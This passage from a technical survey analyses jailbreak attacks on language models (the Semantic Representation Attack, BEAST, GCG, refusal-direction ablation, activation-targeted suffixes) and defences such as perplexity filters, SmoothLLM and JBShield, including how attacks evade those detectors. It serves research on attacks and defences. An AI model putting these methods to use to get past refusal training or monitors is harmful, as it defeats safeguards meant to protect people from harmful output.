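The significance of a perfect score on Llama 2 depends on how the prompts reached the model. The published pseudocode uses Vicuna to compute the probabilities of both the added words and the answer. If the search produced one prompt per request, and the researchers then tried it once on Llama 2, a perfect score would be extraordinary, because every prompt found with Vicuna, an easily jailbroken model, would also have worked on one of the most resistant open models. Meade and colleagues found no consistent transfer of GCG suffixes even between two sizes of Llama 2. If the search instead continued until Llama 2 complied, the researchers may have tried up to 2,500 different prompts per request on it. The score would then reflect repeated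 attempts as much as transfer.

### Success within a minute

Lian and colleagues also compared attacks limited to 15, 30 or 60 seconds per request on a single graphics processor. They used AdvBench and followed the protocol of BEAST, an attack that Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*.

BEAST is an especially useful comparison because, like the Semantic Representation Attack, it extends the request with words that are likely under the model. At each step, BEAST samples several continuations and keeps those that make a fixed affirmative opening most probable, whereas the Semantic Representation Attack targets harmful meaning.

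| Model | Seconds | No attack | GCG | AutoDAN | BEAST | Semantic Representation Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 15 | 5.4% | 43.8% | 75.2% | 77.1% | 95.8% |
| | 60 | | 73.7% | 79.0% | 93.7% | 97.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | 15 | 1.9% | not run | 39.3% | 37.7% | 86.7% |
| | 60 | | not run | 38.3% | 84.8% | 93.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 15 | 21.2% | 18.7% | 97.3% | 42.1% | 100% |
| | 60 | | 26.2% | 98.3% | 57.1% | 99.8% |
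| Guanaco 7B | 15 | 97.3% | 99.2% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 100% |
| | 60 | | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |

#### What counted as a success

Unchanged requests score high on Guanaco because of the protocol. Sadasivan and colleagues have the model answer each prompt five times and count the prompt as a success if at least one answer contains no refusal phrase, such as "Sorry" or "I cannot", even if that answer contains nothing harmful. By this standard, they had already measured 93% for unchanged requests on Guanaco. Because the model complies with nearly everything, the last two rows of the table are almost useless for comparing attacks.

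Five answers also give an attack five chances to succeed. If a model refuses a prompt 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of five answers is not a refusal is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%.

The standard was less misleading in practice than it sounds, at least for BEAST. Sadasivan and colleagues showed crowd workers 50 BEAST prompts with Vicuna 7B's answers. The workers judged that the model had given the harmful information in 96% of cases, while matching refusal phrases put the success rate at 98%. But this check covered only one attack on one model, so it doesn't show whether the standard is reliable for others.

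#### Faster, but how much stronger?

GCG was bound to do badly in these tests because it normally needs far more than a minute. On Mistral, 15 seconds of GCG did worse than no attack. It couldn't run on Vicuna 13B because it needed more memory than the processor had. In the untimed HarmBench tests, it reached 85% and 87.5% on the two Vicuna models.

The Semantic Representation Attack led BEAST by 49 points on Vicuna 13B after 15 seconds and by 8 points after 60 seconds, so most of its advantage on that model was speed. On Mistral, it still led BEAST by 43 points after 60 seconds, but AutoDAN, which does not target meaning, came within two points of a perfect score.

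The Semantic Representation Attack also differs from BEAST in when it stops, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the target. BEAST adds up to 40 tokens and returns the prompt with the lowest loss, while the Semantic Representation Attack tests answers along the way and stops as soon as one passes. A version of BEAST that also tested its intermediate prompts might close some of the gap. The timed tests also did not include Llama 2, on which Sadasivan and colleagues reported a success rate of only 9% for BEAST in one minute.

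#### What the fluency limit contributes

Lian and colleagues ran one experiment that bears directly on whether fluency itself makes the attack work. They attacked Vicuna 13B using different values of the limit $t$, which requires each added token to have a probability above $1/t$.

| Limit $t$ | Minimum token probability | 15 seconds | 60 seconds | 240 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 86.2% | 94.6% | 96.2% |
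| 20 | 0.05 | 86.7% | 93.1% | 96.2% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 77.7% | 86.9% | 96.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 75.4% | 83.1% | 96.2% |

A stricter fluency limit led to success sooner, but after four minutes it made no difference. If fluent prompts made harmful answers more likely, as the coherence-convergence theorem claims, one might expect the stricter settings to stay ahead. The results fit the simpler explanation that a stricter limit leaves fewer words to try. The test isn't conclusive, because the search considered only the 50 most likely tokens at each step, which excluded real gibberish even at the loosest setting.

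### Transfer between open models

In the same timed tests, prompts that the attack found on one model often worked on another. Prompts from a 15-second search on Vicuna 7B succeeded for 84.4% of requests on Vicuna 13B, compared with 28.5% for AutoDAN, 15.8% for BEAST and 2.9% for GCG. Prompts found on Mistral succeeded for 95.4% of requests on Vicuna 13B.

That last figure is higher than the 86.7% from searching on Vicuna 13B directly. A larger model runs more slowly, so the direct search probably tried fewer prompts in 15 seconds. But the gap remained after 60 seconds, at 98.7% against 93.1%. Searching on Mistral may work better because it produces a wider range of words, which is the idea behind SRA+.

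The transfer from Guanaco is more puzzling. Guanaco answers 97.3% of unchanged requests without a refusal phrase, so a search on it should usually end almost at once, before finding much that helps get past a refusal. Yet the resulting prompts raised the success rate on Vicuna 13B from 1.9% to 79.4%, while BEAST's prompts from Guanaco reached only 3.5%.

Lian and colleagues attribute the transfer to their focus on meaning, which they argue carries over between models better than exact wording. But if the search on Guanaco had hardly anything to optimise, almost any short, natural addition may weaken Vicuna's refusals. Adding random likely words to the same requests would test this. Guanaco and Vicuna are also more alike than the phrase "architecturally distant" implies, since both are fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama models.

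### Commercial models

Lian and colleagues attacked OpenAI's commercial models with prompts they had found on open models. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the prompts worked for 82.5% of plain HarmBench requests and 93% of requests that came with a passage. The unchanged requests worked 35% and 62% of the time, respectively.

On GPT-4 Turbo, the prompts worked for 69% of requests with a passage, more than any listed competitor, but for only 20% of plain requests, compared with 41.7% for TAP. Lian and colleagues did not include a much stronger result from HarmBench in their comparison. Mazeika and colleagues had taken prompts that TAP found on one model and tried them on others, and on GPT-4 Turbo these worked for 81.9% of plain requests. That test is the closest counterpart to Lian and colleagues' own, since both reused prompts from elsewhere.

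The 2026 paper moves on to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.3% | 0% |
| GCG, transferred | 31.3% | 0% |
| PAIR | 41.0% | 0% |
| TAP | 43.3% | 0% |
| Original version | 44.3% | 1.7% |
| SRA+ | 46.7% | 18.7% |

On GPT-4.1, SRA+ is only 3.4 points ahead of TAP, or ten requests out of 300, which is too few to establish a real difference. The GPT-5 result is much more notable because SRA+ succeeded with 56 requests on which every competing method failed. The table again leaves out TAP's transferred prompts. Both models are now out of date, and the published tests do not cover their successors.

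#### Longer additions

Lian and colleagues attribute much of the attack's success on GPT-5 to adding several tokens at a time. The attack succeeded on 1.7% of requests when it added one token per step, 16.7% with two, 18.7% with four and 16% with eight. The researchers argue that a single token carries too little meaning to get past the model's safeguards.

Moving from one token to two produced nearly all of the gain. The results for two, four and eight tokens differ by at most eight requests, which could easily be chance. A larger step also makes the shortest possible addition longer, so the extra length could matter more than the choice of whole phrases. Growing additions to the same length one token at a time would separate these explanations.

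#### Filters around the model

Commercial services often place separate filters around a language model. An input filter checks the prompt before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Neither relies on the model's refusal training, so either can stop a jailbreak that the model doesn't refuse.

Lian and colleagues partly blame an output filter for the low success rate on GPT-5. They reached the model through Microsoft's Azure service and write that "in many instances" it had begun a harmful answer when the filter intercepted it. They don't count these cases.

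The notice they reproduce doesn't fully support this account. It gives the prompt as the reason for the block, which points to an input filter. In that case, GPT-5 may never have started to answer, and the block isn't evidence that the attack got past its refusal training. The competing methods' scores of zero could likewise reflect the model's refusals, the filter or both, and SRA+ may have done better partly because the filter missed more of its prompts.

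For a company that deploys such a system, 18.7% is still the relevant figure, because users interact with the model and its filters together. But it doesn't measure how well GPT-5 would have resisted on its own. The attack also leaves the harmful request visible in the prompt, so an input filter that checks a prompt's subject has the same information it would have without the attack.

### Low perplexity and natural text

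Lian and colleagues present natural prompts as one of the attack's main advantages and measure naturalness by perplexity. The table gives the average perplexity of whole prompts, including the request, after a 15-second search.

| Model | No attack | GCG | AutoDAN | BEAST | Semantic Representation Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 27.3 | 753.4 | 60.6 | 82.5 | 24.2 |
| Vicuna 13B | 17.7 | not run | 55.4 | 50.5 | 25.4 |
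| Mistral 7B | 70.1 | 615.8 | 115.7 | 104.5 | 36.8 |
| Guanaco 7B | 44.3 | 372.8 | 57.6 | 113.9 | 26.1 |

On every model except Vicuna 13B, the attack's prompts were more predictable than the original requests, because likely words lower a prompt's average perplexity. More search time lowered the perplexity further, to 18.7 on Vicuna 7B after a minute, whereas GCG's rose to 6,573 and BEAST's to 157. Those two attacks select text for how well it produces the fixed opening, and that text gets stranger the longer they run.

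The contrast with GCG is partly due to length. In the HarmBench tests, the attack added fewer than three tokens on average, and an addition that short scores well on perplexity almost regardless of what it contains. For example, if a 12-token request has a perplexity of 27, adding three tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of 0.001, raises the perplexity of the whole prompt to about 56. Adding 20 such tokens would raise it to about 258.

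Low perplexity is evidence that the text is predictable to a language model, but it doesn't mean that a person would find the prompt natural. Lian and colleagues did not ask people to rate the prompts. Several of the additions they print stop in mid-sentence, and one stops in the middle of a word.

These measurements are for the original version, and the 2026 paper repeats them unchanged. They don't show the predictability of the SRA+ prompts that produced the 99.7% average and the successes on GPT-5.

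### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter with a low cut-off stops more attacks but also rejects more legitimate requests, which can contain typos, rare names, code or other languages.

Like Jain and colleagues, Sadasivan and colleagues set the cut-off at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request. With that filter, BEAST's one-minute success rate on Vicuna 7B fell from 89% to 70%. Lian and colleagues used stricter cut-offs of five, three and one times the average perplexity of the AdvBench requests. On Vicuna 7B, where the average is 27.3 and the highest value is 171, these cut-offs are about 136, 82 and 27.

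The next table shows the attack's success rates after a 15-second search.

| Model | No filter | Five times the average | Three times | The average itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 95.8% | 96.0% | 95.2% | 76.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | 86.7% | 85.2% | 84.0% | 1.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 44.6% |
| Guanaco 7B | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 99.8% |

The two looser filters hardly affected the Semantic Representation Attack. On Vicuna 7B, the loosest filter cut GCG's success rate to 1% and BEAST's to 67.3%. AutoDAN also got past that filter, but its success rate fell to 9.2% on Vicuna 13B when the filter was set at three times the average.

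The strictest filter nearly stopped the attack on Vicuna 13B, where success rates were 1%, 0.4% and 6.2% after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. This is probably because the filter's cut-off for that model is 17.7, below the search's limit of 20. The cut-offs for the other three models are above 20. The defence may be weaker than these figures suggest, because an attacker who knew about the filter could lower the search's limit to 10, which worked about as well as 20 on Vicuna 13B when there was no filter.

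The strict filter would also be hard to use in practice because, by design, it rejects every AdvBench request with above-average perplexity, even when no attack text has been added. Jain and colleagues set a far more lenient cut-off, the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request, and still rejected up to about one in ten ordinary requests. On Vicuna 13B that highest value is 169, almost ten times the strict cut-off, so the strict filter would reject many more ordinary requests.

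Perplexity filters work against GCG because its suffixes are long and strange. Short, fluent additions have neither weakness, and the attack's developers have good evidence for this.

### SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM is a defence that relies on the fragility of optimised prompts. It makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes some characters in each. The model answers every copy, and SmoothLLM returns an answer that matches the majority decision to refuse or comply. A GCG suffix usually stops working after a few such changes, while an ordinary request remains understandable.

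Lian and colleagues tested three kinds of change on 100 requests: swapping characters for others, inserting extra ones and replacing a continuous patch of text.

| Defence | PAIR | AutoDAN | Semantic Representation Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 90% | 92% |
| Swapped characters | 48% | 56% | 100% |
| Inserted characters | 62% | 78% | 96% |
| Replaced patch | 52% | 74% | 100% |

The defence worked against the other two attacks, but the success rate of the Semantic Representation Attack went up. To explain this, Lian and colleagues argue that earlier attacks depend on particular keywords, which random changes destroy, while theirs depends on meaning. They also suggest that misspelled prompts differ from the examples in refusal training, so the model is less likely to refuse them.

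Keywords could explain why the other attacks became less successful, but not why this one became more successful. The point about misspelled prompts could explain an increase, but the effect should also have helped PAIR and AutoDAN, unless the damage to their longer prompts outweighed it.

Repeated attempts could also produce this pattern. The attack searches until an answer passes, so if Lian and colleagues ran the search with the defence switched on, each new variant also got a fresh set of random changes. If each attempt had a 40% chance of getting past the defence, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 92%. If PAIR and AutoDAN had to rely on finished prompts, the defence would lower their scores while this attack got more chances to succeed. It is unclear from the description of the experiment whether this happened, which model was used, or what counted as success.

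The criterion for success matters because garbled requests can produce confused answers. If any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, an answer about the wrong subject would count. Chance may also have contributed, since a rise from 92% to 96% is unremarkable with 100 requests. A rise to 100% under two kinds of change is harder to dismiss as chance.

The experiment again lacks the most useful comparison, which is the unchanged request. If random misspellings alone led the model to answer more harmful requests, the gain would come from SmoothLLM, not the attack. The experiment does suggest that a defence designed to break fragile suffixes offers little protection against an attack whose prompt is almost entirely the request.

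### Semantic smoothing

In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025) propose another defence, called SemanticSmooth. It makes several copies of a prompt, rewords each without changing its meaning, for example by paraphrasing it, and combines the model's responses. One copy of "Tell me how to boil an egg for a salad" might become "How should I cook an egg that I want to put in a salad?"

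Rewording a harmful request leaves it harmful but should disrupt a jailbreak that depends on exact phrasing. Ji and colleagues report strong robustness against handwritten jailbreaks and automated attacks such as GCG and PAIR. They also report that the model still performed well on benchmarks for following instructions and answering questions, which matters because a careless paraphrase can lose details the user needs.

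The attacks they name don't include the Semantic Representation Attack, and Lian and colleagues tested SmoothLLM instead. Testing the attack against paraphrasing would help show how it works. If it relies on the meaning of its prompts, as its developers argue, it should still work after a faithful paraphrase. If it depends on a few particular words at the end of the request, or on an unfinished sentence, a paraphrase would probably change those words or complete the sentence, and the model would receive little more than the original harmful request.

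## Attacks that target the refusal direction inside the model

The attacks described so far all score text, either an exact opening or a whole answer that a judge accepts. Attacks with an activation target score the model's internal activations instead, so they need neither a target phrase nor a judge during the search. The usual target is the refusal direction, which became prominent in 2024 when researchers found that they could switch refusal on and off by changing activations along it. But a model that has stopped refusing may still not give a harmful answer, and in experiments so far, these attacks have stopped refusals much more often than they have produced harmful answers.

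### How to find a refusal direction

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activation vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 26 of them in the small model Gemma-2-2B. One part of each layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part processes each token separately. Both add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. If $h^{(\ell)}$ is a token's vector as it enters layer $\ell$, and $u^{(\ell)}$ is everything the layer adds, then

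$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + u^{(\ell)}.$$

Each layer adds its output to the vector, so a change at one layer carries forward to all later ones. The model computes the first word of its answer from the vector of the last token in the prompt. In a chat product, that token is a marker that comes after the user's words.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They averaged the activation vectors of each group at the same layer and token position, and subtracted one average from the other:

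$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

They did this for every layer and every marker after the instruction, then kept the direction that best controlled refusal in a separate test while changing little else.

Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose developers have again trained a model to refuse cooking questions. The average vector is (4, 5) for the questions it refuses and (1, 1) for the ones it answers. The difference is $r = (3, 4)$. Dividing $r$ by its length, 5, gives the unit vector $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$.

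The projection $h \cdot \hat{r}$ measures how far a vector extends along this direction. If "Tell me how to boil an egg" has the vector (5, 5), its projection is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 5 = 7$. The average is 6.4 for refused questions and 1.4 for answered ones. To remove the direction, we subtract that part of the vector:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r} = (5, 5) - 7 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6).$$

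The new vector has a projection of zero, and everything at right angles to the refusal direction is unchanged.

### Switching refusal off and on

Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer and token in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models then answered many harmful requests they had previously refused. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

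On HarmBench requests, removing the refusal direction succeeded 79.2% of the time on Qwen 7B, about the same as GCG's 79.5%, and unlike GCG, it didn't require a new search for each request. On Llama-2 7B, it succeeded 22.6% of the time with the developer's standing instructions in place and 79.9% without them. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, but scores fell on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

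In the same paper, activations for harmful requests on Qwen 1.8B aligned strongly with the refusal direction, and a random suffix made little difference. A successful adversarial suffix reduced the alignment to roughly the level of harmless requests, and the parts of the model that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. Arditi and colleagues studied only one suffix on one model, but the result raised the possibility of searching directly for suffixes that lower the alignment.

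### More than one direction

Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions that control refusal using gradient descent instead of averaging activations, and found cones of them. A cone contains every combination of a few basic directions with weights of zero or more. In two dimensions, for example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a cone that fills a quarter of the plane.

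They also found refusal directions that work independently, so removing one doesn't affect the other. Directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent, because later layers can mix them. Their learned directions were more precise than the averaged ones and did 40% less damage to TruthfulQA scores on average.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details.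 Removing the safety direction almost ended safety refusals, but the model still refused 30% to 50% of the requests in several other categories.

Changing a single direction can therefore turn refusal on or off, even if that direction doesn't contain everything the model uses to refuse. An attack that suppresses one direction may leave the model able to refuse in other ways.

### Refusing a request and recognising harm

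The refusal direction also doesn't represent harmful meaning, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, even if the model went on to comply. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the closing markers, activations clustered by whether the model would refuse. Subtracting the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones at the earlier position gives a harmfulness direction that is separate from the refusal direction.

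Researchers tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects by asking a model whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although it makes a model refuse harmless requests. Some jailbreaks also affected the two signals differently, weakening the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong.

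In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that jailbreaks differ in whether they suppress the model's refusal signal, its harmfulness signal, or both. On Llama-3.1-8B, role-play prompts lowered only the refusal signal, while prompts that hid the request in computer code lowered both. Prompts from PAIR, which uses another language model to reword requests, lowered the harmfulness signal while the refusal direction remained active. The PAIR prompts still succeeded, so a jailbreak doesn't have to suppress the refusal direction to get an answer. As the model wrote its answers, the harmfulness signal returned strongly for role-play and PAIR prompts, and more weakly for code prompts.

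### Turning the direction into a target

An activation target penalises alignment with the refusal direction. For a prompt $x$ with activation vector $h(x)$, two simple losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}(x) = (h(x) \cdot \hat{r})^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}}(x) = h(x) \cdot \hat{r}.$$

The squared loss is lowest when the projection is zero, while the other loss keeps falling as the projection becomes more negative. The table shows both losses for the egg question with three invented suffixes.

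| Prompt | Activation vector | Projection | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | (5, 5) | 7.0 | 49.00 |
| Suffix A | (2, 0) | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Suffix B | (2, −4) | −2.0 | 4.00 |
| Suffix C | (−6, 6) | 1.2 | 1.44 |

Suffix A has a lower squared loss than B, but B has the lower unsquared loss. A and C have the same loss under both versions, although their vectors are far apart, because both losses depend only on the component along the refusal direction. Suffix A might therefore lead to cooking instructions and suffix C to nonsense.

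An activation target is useful because it changes gradually even while the model refuses every time, whereas a judge would give every attempt the same verdict. It also doesn't favour any particular wording. But it requires the model's weights, and an attacker who has those could remove the refusal direction from the model, so the suffix is useful mainly if it transfers to other models.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that suffixes were more likely to transfer if they pushed activations further from refusal. Changes at right angles to the refusal direction also made transfer more likely, but neither of the losses above rewards them.

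### Five guesses about where refusal happens

*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* describes five activation targets, each of which tests a guess about where in the model refusal happens. Four of them use the same loss with a different set $S$ of layers and token positions:

$$\mathcal{L}_S(x) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(\ell, p) \in S} \left(h_p^{(\ell)}(x) \cdot \hat{r}\right)^2.$$

A penalty at one layer and one token should be enough if refusal depends only on that location, but a wider penalty should work better if refusal is spread across the model. The fifth target applies the penalty at a single location but pushes the projection onto the refusal direction below zero.

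The researchers kept GCG's method of swapping tokens and changed only the loss. For each target, they trained one suffix on Llama-2-7B-Chat for 200 steps and tested it on new requests. The table gives success rates as measured by the absence of stock refusal phrases, the safety classifier Llama Guard, and HarmBench's judge.

| Target | Guess about refusal | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard | HarmBench |
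|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one token | It depends on one place | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Same place, pushed below zero | Opposing it works better than cancelling it | 81% | 3% | 3% |
| One layer, all tokens | It is spread across tokens | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| All layers, one token | It is spread across layers | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| All layers, all tokens | It is spread across the whole model | 91% | 9% | 1% |
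| GCG's fixed opening | | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| No suffix | | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Direction removed | | 98% | 54% | 62% |

The paper concludes that suppressing refusal everywhere works better than targeting a single place, which would suggest that refusal is distributed. That conclusion depends on phrase matching, which counted 39% of the unchanged requests as successes even though neither classifier found any harmful answers among them. According to HarmBench's judge, the narrowest target had the highest success rate, at 4%, and the widest had a rate of 1%. These rates are too low, and come from too few suffixes, to settle where refusal happens.

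The wider targets are also a poor test of the idea. In a chat model, a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. A suffix therefore can't change the activations of the request before it, so some terms in the penalties over all tokens are fixed. The targets that cover all layers use a direction computed at one layer, although the difference between harmful and harmless requests can vary by layer.

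The paper measures convergence speed only by success after 200 steps. Every activation target did at least as well as GCG when success was measured by phrase matching. GCG scored zero under HarmBench's judge, but its suffix had probably not been trained enough. GCG suffixes trained on many requests at once reached 20% on the same model, according to HarmBench figures that Arditi and colleagues reproduce.

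The paper's abstract also reports a 33-fold speed-up, which comes from Soft-GCG, a separate method that targets a fixed opening instead of activations. Soft-GCG adjusts blends of tokens, as PGD does, and took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 for GCG. On the Gemma 3 models, its success rate, measured by phrase matching, fell from 57.7% with 1 billion parameters to 33.6% with 4 billion and zero with 12 billion.

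### Imitating a change to the activations

A suffix can also try to reproduce the activations that a direct intervention would cause. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, added a steering vector, a direction associated with some behaviour, to the activations at the markers just before the answer. Akar recorded the result and searched for a suffix that produced the same activations without the intervention. If $t_{\ell,p}$ is the recorded vector at layer $\ell$ and position $p$, the loss is

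$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \sum_{\ell, p} \left\lVert h_p^{(\ell)}(q, s) - t_{\ell,p} \right\rVert^2,$$

where $q$ is the request and $s$ the suffix. Unlike a penalty on the projection, this loss also takes account of changes at right angles to the vector.

Akar first tried a harmless behaviour, answering English questions in German. On Gemma-2-2B, suffixes trained to imitate the German vector worked for 86.7% of 30 questions, close to the 90% from adding the vector itself. GCG targeting a German opening sentence reached only 36.7%, although Akar tried just one such sentence. On Qwen3-1.7B, the rates were 96.7% and 83.3%. For this task, an activation target was a good alternative to a fixed phrase.

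Refusal was harder. Akar reversed the refusal vector to push the model towards answering, and tested it on 22 harmful requests, each from a different category.

| Model | Measure | GCG's fixed opening | Activation target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 13.6% | 27.3% |
| | No refusal phrase | 36.4% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HarmBench | 50.0% | 40.9% |
| | No refusal phrase | 100% | 90.9% |

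According to HarmBench's judge, the activation target succeeded on three more requests on Gemma and two fewer on Qwen. With so few requests, neither difference is convincing. Doubling the number of steps raised the activation target's score to 31.8% on Gemma and 54.5% on Qwen, so the shorter search had ended before the score stopped improving.

The suffixes mostly transferred poorly. A suffix that Akar trained on all 22 requests together succeeded for 45.5% of them on Gemma-2-2B and for 31.8% of 22 new requests. It succeeded for no requests on the larger Gemma-2-9B and for 9.1% on an older model of the same size. One Qwen suffix transferred better, with a 40% success rate on another small Qwen model.

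The suffixes were also as unreadable as GCG's. Akar tried to fix this by having another language model rewrite the suffix as fluent text halfway through the search. For German, this helped the suffixes work on new questions and on other models. For refusal, it usually made no difference or reduced success. In one test, success on the training requests fell from 45% to 10%. The search continued after the rewrite, so the final text was not necessarily fluent.

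### The ceiling on Gemma-2-2B

Akar added the reversed refusal vector directly to Gemma-2-2B's activations, without any suffix, to find out how much a perfect imitation could achieve. The table shows the results for the same 22 requests at four strengths.

| Strength of the vector | HarmBench | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 22.73% | 63.64% |
| Second | 50.00% | 81.82% |
| Third | 50.00% | 90.91% |
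| Strongest | 40.91% | 77.27% |

At most, the model gave harmful answers to 11 of the 22 requests. At the third strength, 20 of its answers contained no stock refusal phrases, but at least 9 of those did not count as harmful under HarmBench's test. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the refusal direction mainly controls the outward signs of refusal.

These results limit what the suffix attack can achieve, because the search only rewards resemblance to the recorded activations. A suffix with a loss of zero would exactly reproduce the state in which the model answered half of the requests. A longer search or a better optimiser would bring the suffix closer to that state, but the attacker would need a better vector to raise that limit.

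A suffix can still exceed this limit, because one that misses the target may do better by chance and the model can also respond to the suffix's own words. By phrase matching, Akar's suffixes reached 90.9% at the second strength, where the vector reached 81.8%. The 50% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 22 requests, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 31% to 69%.

Akar's ceiling also applies to one particular intervention, which added the vector at four layers and only at the markers before the answer. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and token. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* tested that stronger intervention on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where HarmBench's judge counted 62% of the answers as successful attacks and phrase matching counted 98%. The models differ, so the 12-point gain over Akar's ceiling may not come from the intervention,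 but both experiments show that turning off refusal doesn't guarantee a harmful answer.

Matching the target more closely wouldn't necessarily help either. Akar found no strong difference in how closely the German and refusal suffixes matched their targets, although the German ones were far more successful.

### Defences that read activations

Defenders can use the same signals to detect jailbreaks. The detector JBShield compares a prompt's activations with two directions. The "toxic" direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the "jailbreak" direction separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. JBShield flags a prompt only if it scores above the threshold for both directions. In its developers' tests on Llama-3-8B, no attack based on GCG succeeded against JBShield, even when the attack took the detector into account.

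Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, got different results with suffixes that weakened refusal while keeping the toxic score below its threshold. In their main tests, up to 53.4% of these suffixes produced a harmful answer without being detected. The search found suffixes for only 88 of the 100 requests, so the attack worked for at most 47. When they recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of examples, the share of suffixes that succeeded ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%. A second part of JBShield, which adjusts activations to restore refusal, reduced the attack's success rate in the main tests to at most 30.7%.

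JBShield's weak point was its rule that both scores must be high to raise an alarm. The jailbreak score was above its threshold for every suffix, but the low toxic score prevented an alarm. JBShield also measured each signal at only one layer, so an attacker had to control very little.

Derya and Sunar replaced it with Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which measures alignment with the refusal direction at three layers and five token positions. The resulting 15 numbers form a kind of fingerprint. RTV compares a prompt's fingerprint $f$ with those of known harmless prompts and known plain harmful ones, and raises an alarm if it is unlike both. The distance from a group with average $\mu$ is

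$$d(f) = \sqrt{(f - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu)},$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how much the numbers vary within the group and how they vary together. With a single number, this is the distance from the average in standard deviations. Suppose that the alignment averages −0.3 for harmless prompts and 0.4 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. A prompt at 0.05 lies between the averages but is 3.5 standard deviations from each, so it looks suspicious. A plain harmful request raises no alarm because the model should refuse it anyway.

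RTV detected all 164 suffix attacks that had got past JBShield's toxic test, using a threshold meant to produce false alarms for 5% of ordinary prompts. With a limit of 1% false alarms, it detected 81.1% of them. RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks, while JBShield needs 30 of each type.

RTV was less reliable against some older attacks. It detected 88% of GCG prompts, compared with JBShield's 98%. It did worse on attacks that write fluent text, detecting 72% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of PAIR prompts, compared with 97% and 77% for JBShield. Derya and Sunar suggest that PAIR's natural wording produces activations close to those of harmless requests.

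When Derya and Sunar attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works, the success rate was 7%, and the search took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. They attribute this to a conflict between weakening refusal and looking harmless. That explanation is doubtful, because Arditi and colleagues found that a successful suffix made activations more like those of harmless requests. The attack may instead be difficult because it has to match 15 related numbers at once. Derya and Sunar tested RTV only on Llama-3-8B and did not try attacks that directly change the vectors representing the input tokens.

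### Defences that change activations

Chua and colleagues used their finding about the two signals to train a more robust model. For a harmful prompt, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosines between the activations and the harmfulness and refusal directions. The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

which is zero only when both signals reach the level $m$. If $m$ is 0.5 and the cosines are 0.7 and 0.1, the loss is 0.4, all of it due to the weak refusal signal. A similar loss applies while the model writes its answer, so that it can still refuse after a jailbreak has disguised the request. For harmless prompts, the training pushes both signals down.

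The defence reduced the average success rate of four attacks by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B. The models also refused fewer harmless requests than before. The defence is meant to stop attackers who can only send prompts, so these results provide little evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who has the defended model's weights.

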